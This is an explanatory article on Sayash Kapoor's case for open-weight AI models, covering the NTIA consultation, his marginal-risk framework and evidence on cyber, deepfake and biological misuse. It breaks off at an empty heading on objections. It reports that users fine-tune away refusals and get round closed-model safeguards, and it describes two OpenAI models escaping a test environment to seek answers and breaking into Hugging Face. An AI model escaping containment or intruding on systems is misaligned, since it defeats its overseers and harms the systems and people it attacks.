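# Sayash Kapoor on open-weight AI models: his arguments, policy comments and disputes

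## Sayash Kapoor and the question of releasing model weights

Sayash Kapoor is a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI systems and writes on AI policy. Since 2023 he has argued, mostly in texts with many co-authors, that governments should not restrict the release of AI model weights without evidence that release adds risk. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model, change it and pass it on. Only some AI companies publish their weights. In late 2023 President Biden ordered a public consultation on what the US government should do about published weights, and Kapoor was among the researchers who responded.

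Kapoor has completed his doctorate at Princeton and will join the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley, as an assistant professor. His home page, *Sayash Kapoor*, gives autumn 2027 as the start date. Much of his public writing is joint work with Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) criticised dubious and harmful AI products already on the market. Their newsletter, which once had the same title, is now called *AI as Normal Technology*, after an April 2025 essay that they are expanding into a second book. The essay's central idea is that AI may well transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. Their work on open models began more than a year before the essay, and they now list a February 2024 piece on the subject among the newsletter's foundational texts. In November 2026 they founded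 a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), with Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor's main collaborator on open models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) said it would study how society adapts to advanced AI.

Kapoor was a senior fellow at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, which campaigns for open AI. Its strategy statement, *Owners, not renters*, puts that cause at the centre of its work. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, also drafted a joint letter to the government's consultation, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The fellowship probably came after Kapoor's main texts on open models, which date from December 2023 to March 2024, because the Mozilla Foundation's *Sayash Kapoor* page describes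 a project of essays and a conference on AI as normal technology, which fits 2025 better.

His co-authors' affiliations matter at least as much. Kapoor's principal paper on the subject, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), has 25 authors. Most worked at universities or research institutes, but others came from Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI, Mozilla AI and the Open Source Initiative, all of which release, host or promote open models. A note on the first page states that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily their employers'. The group was still not a neutral panel. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but where the evidence is thin, its reading needs the same checking as any interested party's.

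### What a person with the weights can do

A language model turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the billions of numbers it multiplies by. They start out close to random, and during training an algorithm adjusts them little by little until the model's output suits the developer's purpose. Training takes most of the money and computing power. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, pointed out that anyone who obtains the trained weights can skip that process and go straight to adapting the model.

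With a closed model, the customer sends text to the developer's servers and gets an answer back, but the weights stay on those servers. The developer can log the request, refuse it, change the model from one day to the next, or cut the customer off. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. OpenAI allowed this for GPT-3.5 in January 2024. But customers can use only the methods the developer offers, at the price the developer sets.

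Someone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it by any method and on any data. They can also quantize it, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine, or prune it by deleting unneeded parts. And they can read the intermediate values it computes, as researchers often do when studying how these systems work internally. They need no one's permission to do any of this, although a licence may formally forbid some uses.

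A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Kapoor and colleagues call a foundation model "open" if its weights are widely available, even if the developer does not publish the training data or code. The developer may also restrict who can download the model, for instance by age, and attach conditions of use. All other foundation models count as closed. Kapoor and colleagues concede that this two-way split is reductive, since access to a model comes in many degrees. They keep it because many of the risks people attribute to open models arise when the developer gives up exclusive control of the weights.

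"Open source" is a stricter standard than "open-weight", but companies often use it for models that meet only the weaker one. The Open Source Initiative, the body that decides which software licences qualify as open source, was still working out what the term should mean for AI when the consultation opened. The definition it adopted in October 2024 requires a developer to provide the code and detailed information about the training data along with the weights, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Meta's Llama 2 is open-weight but not open source. Anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download the weights, but Meta did not release the training data and its licence rules out certain uses.

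The gap also limits how useful open weights are for research. Researchers with the weights can measure how biased a model's answers are, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they also need the training data to find out whether the model copied that bias from the data or amplified it. Arguments for open source therefore do not automatically apply to open weights, which are the subject of nearly everything Kapoor has written on openness.

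### Five properties of open-weight models

Kapoor and his co-authors trace both the benefits and the risks of open-weight models to five properties that set them apart from closed ones.

Broader access comes first, and it is true almost by definition, since more people can get hold of an open-weight model, including people the developer meant to exclude. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week the weights were circulating on file-sharing networks. Even with the weights, not everyone can use a large model, because running one takes expertise and expensive hardware.

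Greater customizability covers the adaptation methods described above. The authors acknowledge that it also lets users fine-tune a model to remove its trained refusal of harmful requests. They add that something similar happens with closed models when the developer sells fine-tuning. Open and closed models therefore differ less on this property than it seems, though the seller of a closed model can inspect the training examples and turn a customer away.

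The third property is local use. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records or account data to an outside company. For organisations under strict rules on where data may go, this can decide whether they use such a model.

A developer also cannot recall a release. It can ask the sites that distribute the weights to take them down, which will slow further copying, but people who already have copies can keep them and share them over peer-to-peer networks. Of the five properties, this one does the most to make open release a policy problem. The developer of a closed model can respond to a dangerous use by blocking it or withdrawing the model, but neither is possible after an open release, so any judgement about safety has to be made beforehand. Permanence also has a benefit for science. Closed developers regularly retire old models, and scientists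 who relied on them can no longer repeat their experiments.

The last property is weak monitoring, which varies with where the model runs. On a private computer, only the user sees what the model is doing. On a general cloud service such as Microsoft Azure, the provider rents out computing power and the model's developer sees nothing by default. Companies that specialise in hosting models, such as Together and Amazon with its Bedrock service, know which models are running, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with them. That would catch careless users and some malicious ones, but hardly anyone who ran the model on their own computer.

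Fine-tuning is the clearest example of how open weights can be both useful and dangerous. A team that wants a model to work well in Thai can take an open-weight model trained mostly on English and train it further on Thai text. Researchers did this in 2023 and got better results in Thai than earlier open models had given. The same software can also make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, if the training examples show it complying. A developer that publishes weights has no technical means of allowing the first use while preventing the second. If it withholds the weights to prevent the second, it also prevents the first, unless it offers that service itself.

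The list cannot settle whether release is wise, because people on both sides can accept all five properties and still disagree about how much harm or good follows from each. It also omits capability, since closed models have that too. But Kapoor and his co-authors note that more capable models have greater potential for both use and misuse, and the consequences of an irreversible release grow accordingly. They therefore built on the list a framework for assessing marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models or existing technology already allow.

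### The 2023 executive order and the NTIA's request for comment

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI. In section 4.6 he told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public on models with widely available weights, then report on their risks and benefits and recommend policy. The NTIA handled the consultation and the report.

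The consultation formally covered only "dual-use foundation models". Under the order's definition, such a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts, without human labels). It must have at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

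Under the order, a model with dangerous capabilities meets the definition even if its developer has added technical measures to stop users from accessing those capabilities, whether the model is open or closed. Many of the open models in wide use at the time had around seven billion parameters, too few to meet the definition's size condition, but the NTIA said it was also interested in hearing about models outside the definition.

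The NTIA published its questions in February 2024, in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, and gave the public 30 days to reply. It asked nine numbered questions, or 52 counting sub-questions. Some were about definitions, such as whether "widely available" should mean that 10,000 organisations have the weights, that a million do, or that the weights are on the open internet. Others were closer to forecasting, such as how long it takes for an open model to match a closed one. The NTIA also asked whether anyone can regain control of weights after they have spread, what duties hosting sites should have, and whether the computing power used in training is a sound measure of risk in the long run.

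Before Kapoor and his colleagues submitted anything, the NTIA had cited a December 2023 brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others in its background section. It cited the brief to support the point that open models allow more outside scrutiny, and again on degrees of openness. The agency also asked how the security risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and of other software and information sources. Kapoor and his co-authors wanted policymakers to make that comparison, though the wording alone does not prove that the NTIA took it from them.

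NTIA (2024) reported in April that it had received 332 written comments, and the agency repeated that figure in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. The Open Source Initiative gave a figure of 362, which some later accounts repeat. The comments came from technology companies, investors, trade associations, civil-society groups and academics. Kapoor was among the signatories of one sent in March 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, after the NTIA had delivered its report.

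### Kapoor's policy work on openness

Kapoor keeps a public list of his policy work that runs from 2021 to October 2026. These are the entries on open models and on the dual-use models of the executive order, together with two research publications on the same subject:

- **December 2023:** *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, issue brief, Stanford HAI, with Bommasani and others
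- **February 2024:** *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, research paper, with Bommasani and others
- **March 2024:** response to the NTIA's request for comment, with Alondra Nelson and others
- **2024:** response to a request for comments on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models, submitted to the US AI Safety Institute, with Mihir Kshirsagar, Narayanan and Benedikt Stroebl
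- **2024:** article in *Science* on governing open foundation models, with Bommasani and others

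## The benefits Kapoor claims and what he asked the US government to do

On 27 March 2024 Kapoor and 20 other researchers answered the NTIA's request for comment in a six-page letter. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence published it (Stanford HAI, 2024), but the signatories wrote in a personal capacity. The three contacts were Kapoor, Bommasani and Kevin Klyman of Stanford. Sixteen of the 21 signatories had also worked on the February paper. Its co-authors from Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face did not sign the letter, but Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative and Victor Storchan of Mozilla AI did.

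The signatories mainly asked for more evidence on marginal risk. They wanted the NTIA to have federal agencies assess it, fund research on it and consider it when buying AI systems. They thought there was too little evidence for the agency to make a decisive recommendation about the risks of open-weight models, or to justify substantive requirements on developers. They made an exception for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII, which includes AI-generated sexual images of real people), which they already considered serious harms. Even for these, they thought the best point to intervene might be after the model's release. They also asked the government to consider making developers disclose more to officials and the public, and asked it not to burden open developers more than better-resourced closed ones.

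They ended by urging regulators to broaden access to safe models, "not restrict access to open ones". This goes further than asking for more research, but they did not ask for a promise never to restrict weights. Their position depends on how much good open weights do.

### Innovation and science

Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models help innovation because a company can run them locally and customise them, adapting them to its own confidential data and to purposes the developer never considered. But open developers usually miss out on the user feedback that helps closed developers improve the next version. When everyone customises a model differently, its use also fragments and developers lose economies of scale. Merging, which combines the weights of separately adapted models, might recover some of the loss. These drawbacks appear in the February paper but not in the letter, where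 the signatories presented innovation simply as an advantage.

Developers have since adopted open-weight models widely. In a survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), run with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. The most common difficulty was the cost of infrastructure or computing, named by 27%, while 26% named security, privacy or compliance. The latter figure complicates the claim that local use eases worries about data, because a company that runs a model in-house removes one outside party but then has to secure the system itself.

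Open weights keep old models available for repeat experiments, and they also let scientists do work that a closed developer would prevent. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that used a language model to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. The researchers needed a model without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the output they wanted to study.

The authors concede that research on bias is not the only kind that needs more than model weights. Other work also needs the training data, or checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. NTIA's report on the consultation, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), gives an example. EleutherAI had told the agency about Google researchers who studied how language models memorise harmful material. The researchers credited EleutherAI's public release of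 its dataset as well as its models, and said the work would otherwise have been impossible.

The signatories also claimed that closed models cannot provide these benefits, but some commenters disagreed. The research organisation RAND told the NTIA that "structured access", in which a developer gives people controlled access without publishing the weights, could offer many of the same benefits with less risk. That seems right for much safety research, but it is less convincing for reproducibility, because the developer can later withdraw the access that others need to repeat a study.

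### Transparency

Kapoor and his co-authors claim that developers who publish weights, besides letting others inspect their models directly, tend to disclose more about how they build and distribute them. They based this on *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which Kapoor wrote with Bommasani, Klyman and others. The index scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. According to the letter, open developers were ahead on nine of 13 major dimensions of transparency, often by a wide margin. The signatories added that publishing weights does not guarantee transparency about data sources, labour practices or energy use.

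Only three of those ten companies, Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI, had open flagship models, so the sample was small. Open developers still led in 2025, but their lead depended heavily on IBM. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), again including Kapoor, scored 13 companies, five of which had open-weight flagship models. Based on the published scores, open developers averaged about 50 out of 100 and closed developers about 35. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and without it the open average drops to 39.

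DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the best-known open developers, averaged 30, below the average for closed developers. Meta's score had halved in a year, and among the six companies scored in all three editions, it fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025.

In 2025, open developers had higher average scores than closed developers on 10 of 15 dimensions, or on 7 of 15 without IBM. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 9 of 13, because many of the indicators changed. Open developers led on training data, computing power and basic information about the model. Closed developers led on five dimensions: usage data, monitoring after release, acceptable-use policies, safeguards on the model, and safeguards on products built on it. Open developers' lower scores on several of these would be expected if they can't see how people use their models.

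Openness may not be the cause of the lead. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and Writer keeps its weights closed. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more reason to ask what went into a model. No company, open or closed, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. So the 2024 claim holds on average, but users can infer little from it about the open-weight model they are likely to pick. The separate benefit of letting outsiders examine the weights doesn't depend on these scores.

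### Competition and control

Kapoor and colleagues estimated that renting the computing power to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. A company that starts from published weights avoids that expense and can compete on the product it builds. The researchers expected more competition only in these downstream markets, and thought open weights were unlikely to reduce concentration in chips and computing, where a few companies dominate.

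The signatories also argued that open-weight models could reduce "algorithmic monoculture", in which many products rely on the same model and can all fail in the same way. Users can customise open-weight models more deeply, so products built on them should differ more. But the signatories conceded that most downstream developers build on a few open models, which limits the variety.

Figures for 2026 suggest that there is real competition downstream. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights. At the start of September, the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index of capability and cost 60% as much. Mozilla is not a neutral source, and the OpenRouter figures cover developers who shop around, not customers who buy directly from companies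 such as OpenAI or Google, so they can't show who holds most of the market.

Seven of those eight models came from Chinese developers. In 2024 the signatories had called the United States "a global leader in open foundation models" and given this as a reason to protect such models. The United States is no longer a leader among the open models that OpenRouter's customers use most.

The NTIA also cautioned that a large company may publish weights to strengthen its own position, since outsiders then improve its technology for free and may adopt its design as a standard. It added that several open models could make the market look competitive while the same few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff.

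In the February paper, Kapoor and colleagues describe another benefit, which is hardly developed in the letter. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will and won't do, but people who have a model's weights can set different limits for their own setting. Kapoor and colleagues consider this important because models increasingly shape how people find information and communicate, much as social media platforms do. They attach no caveat to this benefit, though the same freedom lets a user remove refusals that almost everyone would want to keep.

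In the paper, Kapoor and his co-authors called the size of the economic benefits "largely undocumented" and asked competition regulators to measure it. If customers choose models mainly for their quality, openness itself may contribute less than its supporters think. The letter to the NTIA omits the admission about size, and its signatories stated the benefits as facts while asking for substantial evidence of risk. One can defend this difference by arguing that whoever wants to restrict something should carry the burden of proof, but people who expect severe harm would place that burden differently.

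### Rules that weigh more on open developers

Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argued in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a ten-author brief for Stanford HAI, that the same rule can be much harder for some developers to follow than for others. An article in *Science* took up the subject in 2024. The brief's main example was liability for what users do with a model, an idea that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had floated. Closed developers have enough control over use that some already offered their customers protection against copyright claims, but an open developer would be liable for versions of its model that it had never seen.

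Watermarking raises the same difficulty. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that lets software recognise the output as machine-made. Several governments had endorsed the technique by late 2023. But the methods then available for language models depended on users following set procedures, and they stopped working once someone modified the model, for example by fine-tuning it. A law that made developers responsible for watermarks on all later output would therefore require something open developers had no technical means of doing. Bommasani and colleagues thought tracking the origin of trustworthy content was more promising, since only people acting in good faith need to cooperate.

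They also worried that existing law rewarded companies for keeping their training data secret. Artists sued Stability AI over its use of public datasets that allegedly contained their work, but a company that trained on the same material without disclosing it would be harder to sue. They concluded that compulsory disclosure of training data might help in some cases. They objected to rules that penalise openness but were willing to regulate developers in other ways.

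The obvious reply is that a developer who can't monitor or withdraw a product should be more careful about releasing it. The NTIA observed that methods which protect closed models, such as screening the data that users send, do not work reliably on open-weight ones. On this view, open developers bear a heavier burden because they are less able to prevent harm. They can't control later uses of a model, but they can decide whether to release it.

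This reply answers the complaint about fairness well, but it doesn't settle how strict the rules should be. No developer can guarantee what strangers will do with a model, so making developers liable for all of it would discourage them from releasing fairly harmless models as well as dangerous ones. That could amount to a ban that no legislator had openly defended. Kapoor and colleagues did not ask for a blanket exemption. They wrote that governments should pursue policies with high compliance costs for open developers only with "sufficient justification", by which they mean evidence of marginal risk.

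### The NTIA's report and the 2025 AI Action Plan

The NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. It advised the government not to restrict the weights of dual-use foundation models for now, but to prepare for the possibility. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. In its fact sheet that day, NTIA (2024) emphasized openness and presented the advice as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available.

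The NTIA proposed a monitoring system in which officials would collect evidence on specific risks, compare it with thresholds chosen in advance, and consider acting when a risk crossed one. The report gives the example of a model that helps someone build a weapon. If a person with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon with the model's help, using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. The agency admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of these risks.

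Restrictions work best before a dangerous capability appears in any open-weight model, so the agency wanted to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it. In September 2026, Mozilla put that gap at about four months, which leaves very little time to test a capability, agree that it is dangerous and write a rule.

In its report, the agency used marginal risk as its method and defined it much as the letter had. It went further by counting only risks that came from future models and exceeded what already-released weights allowed, reasoning that a restriction can do little about weights people already have. It warned that the existence of unsafe models did not by itself make it wise to release another equally unsafe one. It also saw a weakness in relying on evidence, since proof that a restriction was needed might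 emerge only after developers had built or released the models.

The NTIA and the signatories both favoured more research and thought that in many cases the most effective measures would be downstream of the models. But the NTIA was more willing to impose requirements. It recommended mandatory audits of some closed models where the government had the authority, and criteria for which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights.

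The NTIA used the letter in its report. It quoted the letter in its endnotes, under Bommasani's name, on marginal risk and competition, and repeatedly cited the February paper on innovation and research, including the paper's caveats. But many other commenters asked for the same test, among them Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the agency had asked about comparative risk in its original questions. The commenters weren't all independent of one another. A passage that the NTIA quotes from the AI Policy and Governance Working Group also appears word for word in the letter. The citations show that officials read Kapoor's work and found it useful, but they don't show whether it changed the recommendation.

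The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also left weights unrestricted, but for a different reason. The NTIA had advised waiting because the evidence was limited, whereas the new administration wanted to encourage open models for their value to business, research and American influence abroad. It let developers decide whether to release their models and gave the NTIA the job of helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open ones. It planned to evaluate advanced models for national-security risks but set no thresholds for restricting weights. The plan also did not include the government-wide assessments of marginal risk that Kapoor and his co-signatories had put first.

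## The marginal-risk test and the evidence on misuse

In their February 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues set out a procedure for assessing marginal risk. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation. The procedure comes from threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system, how they would do it and what defences already exist. It covers only deliberate misuse, and analysts apply it to one kind at a time because a model can add a lot of risk in one area and almost none in another.

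### The six steps

The framework has these steps:

1. Name the threat: the kind of misuse, how people would carry it out, and who they are. A lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and resources.
2. Establish how much of this misuse already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, whether technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing child sexual abuse material.
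4. Look for evidence of what open models add. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds nothing, but one that users can adapt to make sexual images of a particular person may add a great deal.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, allowing for new defences as well as existing ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

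The marginal risk of a release depends on the baseline, the situation the analyst compares it with. In an invented example, criminals cause 100 incidents a year with existing tools. The number would rise to 120 if a developer offered a new model only through its own servers, and to 130 if it published the weights. The marginal risk of publishing the weights is then 30 incidents a year compared with existing tools, but only 10 compared with a closed release.

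Kapoor and colleagues accept either baseline. They warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since users can sometimes get around its safeguards. If the safeguards in the invented example were so weak that the closed model led to 128 incidents, keeping the weights private would prevent only two.

The subtraction is also valid only if an open release leaves the risk from closed models unchanged. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Publishing weights could therefore also raise the 120, and an analyst who tested the two models side by side would miss the increase.

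### Seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research. They identified seven kinds of misuse that people had linked to open models, chose one study of each, and rated how well it covered each step.

| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | absent |
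| Cyberattacks | partial | absent | partial | absent | partial | absent |
| Disinformation | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | clear |
| Biological attacks | clear | absent | partial | absent | absent | absent |
| Voice-cloning scams | clear | partial | partial | partial | partial | clear |
| NCII | clear | partial | absent | partial | partial | absent |
| Child sexual abuse material | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear |

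Kapoor and colleagues judged six of the seven studies incomplete, and four of those had no evidence of marginal risk. The disinformation study, for instance, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but not that the extra text would persuade anyone. It also left out the cost of spreading propaganda, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was probably much larger than the cost of writing it. The study of biological attacks did not compare open models with the internet, or with closed models whose safeguards a user had defeated.

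The exception was a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues of child sexual abuse material. On the forums they examined, photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material, but most of the computer-generated images came from Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models. The study also described specific new harms. People can use images of abused children to train a model that produces more, and police may have to search through realistic fakes to find real victims.

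Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but that it doesn't demonstrate added risk on its own. Some of the low ratings also reflect the studies' purposes, since the selection criteria did not require a comparison between open models and anything else. The survey covers only one study per subject, chosen by the raters, which is a small sample of a large literature. It is good evidence that these six papers did not prove added risk, but it provides little evidence of how large the risk was.

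### Finding software flaws

The authors then worked through two cases themselves. For cybersecurity, they chose automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers start with an advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders must guard against all of them. But both sides had automated tools for finding flaws long before language models.

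Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for flaws in code with open models, although sellers on the dark web were advertising products for the purpose. When the researchers showed ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 the same faulty code, both models found the flaw. Keeping a model closed would not necessarily stop misuse, because a request to check code for flaws looks much the same from a programmer as from an attacker. Defenders could also use models, and they had better access to the systems they were protecting. The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time, but said that other cyber risks, such as writing malware, needed a separate analysis.

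They said the conclusion assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best detection tools, and would invest in using them. It also assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

By September 2024 Kapoor was more concerned about what attackers could build around a model. He and three colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2024) commented on draft guidelines for managing misuse from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They wanted developers to test for offensive agents, AI systems that can carry out an attack over many steps and adapt to defences. They pointed out that attackers might gain as much from better tools and more computing power as from a new generation of models. They also suggested giving makers of critical software early access to new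 models so they could fix flaws first.

In April 2026 Anthropic similarly withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. One of the flaws was 27 years old. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to the model so that they could repair their software.

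This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the balance would not change dramatically. Defenders did have better tools, as assumed, but only because Anthropic kept the weights private. If it had published them, attackers would have got the model on the same day as everyone else.

Open models may not have been far behind closed ones. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In June 2026 Stegmüller reported in *GLM-5.2*, on the German hardware site Hardwareluxx, that it was about as good at finding flaws as models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a single trade-press report, and finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. But if the comparison is right, early access gives defenders a head start of months at most.

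The following month, GLM-5.2 proved useful for defence. An autonomous AI agent system had broken into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's security staff first tried to analyse the log with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

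The episode supports two of the 2024 arguments, that open models can help defenders and that closed providers struggle to tell a defender from an attacker. It also shows that defenders do not always have better access to the best tools. Hugging Face has an interest in open models, but it said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The intruders were two OpenAI models. According to the California Assembly paper, OpenAI was testing them with their usual safety restrictions reduced or disabled when they escaped the test environment to look for the answers. So the breach did not involve criminals misusing published weights.

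Step four requires evidence of how much risk an open release would add, and neither Mythos nor the breach shows that. But the 2024 verdict was about models that could recognise a known kind of error in a short piece of code, and it no longer applies to models that can find and exploit flaws by themselves.

### Sexual images and the New Jersey testimony

By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) considerable and good defences hard to find. People had long made such images with Photoshop or face-swapping programs, but open image models let users create sexual images of specific people, and once someone has shared a model adapted for this, others can use it with little skill. Developers of closed image models can enforce safeguards against this, but users of open models can easily remove them.

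They thought that limiting the spread of image models was generally not feasible, because many run on a phone or a laptop and those already in circulation will stay there. They did not conclude that developers should stop releasing these models, and called instead for a crackdown on models adapted specifically to make NCII and on distribution of the images. The largest open-weight language models are much harder to run, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) attributes most of the misuse risk from them to well-resourced actors.

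A week after the paper appeared, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Reducing harm from deepfakes*, told a New Jersey Assembly committee that restricting AI developers would be "infeasible and ineffective". Their reasons were that existing models could already produce convincing fakes, that nobody can track what people do on their own computers, and that the same tools have legitimate uses, such as narrating books for blind readers.

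Kapoor and Narayanan proposed targeting the sites where the images circulate. Two nonprofit services let victims register intimate images so that participating platforms can remove copies as soon as someone uploads them, but YouTube and X had not joined either service. Kapoor and Narayanan also named websites that profit from the trade, including one where users could offer bounties for models of particular people.

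Kapoor and his co-authors acknowledged how little anyone had measured. The last estimate they knew of for the quantity of deepfake non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) dated from October 2020, before the open image models in question existed. The paper therefore based its verdict on NCII on reported incidents and on how easily users could remove safeguards. It had no count comparing open and closed models. For voice-cloning scams, the available figures did not show the rise that headlines suggested. Americans reported losing $76 million in 2022 to impostors posing as friends or family, and $68 million in 2023, when cloning tools had become much easier to get. Nobody knew how many of those scams used a cloned voice.

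New Jersey later created civil and criminal penalties for producing and disseminating deceptive audio or visual media (*P.L. 2025, Chapter 40*). StateScoop reported that the push for the law came from a case in which high-school students made and shared explicit AI images of a classmate.

The argument that restrictions come too late is convincing for image models that anyone can already download, but weaker for abilities that no open model has yet. Technical protections have also improved somewhat. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that removing harmful topics from a model's training data protects open models better than later adjustments do. But it calls the protections for open models immature, and notes that people have modified many of these models to perform harmful tasks or to remove their safeguards.

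### Trials of AI help with biology

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle to such an attack. The results of two larger experiments from 2026 are more complicated.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend eight weeks in a real laboratory, working without guidance on tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. They randomly gave about half the participants access to leading AI models and the internet, and the rest access to the internet alone. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could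 easily be due to chance.

Yet the AI group got slightly further on most steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is consistent with a modest benefit or none, and makes a very large one unlikely for the models of mid-2025. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

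AI made much more difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This study was smaller, with 57 participants, and answering questions about laboratory work doesn't show that someone can do it.

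The more practical skill matters, the more reassuring the gap between the two results is. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* disputes the usual view that hands-on knowledge is a major barrier, arguing that models can put much of it into words. The RAND researchers obtained accurate technical instructions from three 2024 models, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. But Hong and colleagues came closer to the risk in question by testing what novices could do with models' explanations, rather than only what the models could explain.

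Both 2026 experiments used closed models from leading companies. In the invented example, this corresponds to measuring the step from 100 incidents to 120, not the step from 120 to 130. Still, Hong and colleagues used models without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations, so their participants had something close to what an open model offers. In the other study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards. If closed models provide such information that easily, releasing open models adds less risk.

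The evidence on misuse may be changing. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers misuse of its Claude models since December 2025. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report described five cases of biological research that could have helped someone develop weapons, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved. Volz reported in the *New York Times* article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate. Kapoor and colleagues had described the same difficulty in cybersecurity. But Anthropic could see the activity and stop it, which the developer of an open model could not have done.

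The company also said its recent models restrict more biological queries, KEYT reported. Where such safeguards work, the baseline risk from closed models falls, so the marginal risk of an open release rises even if the open model is no more capable than before.

### Objections to marginal risk as a test

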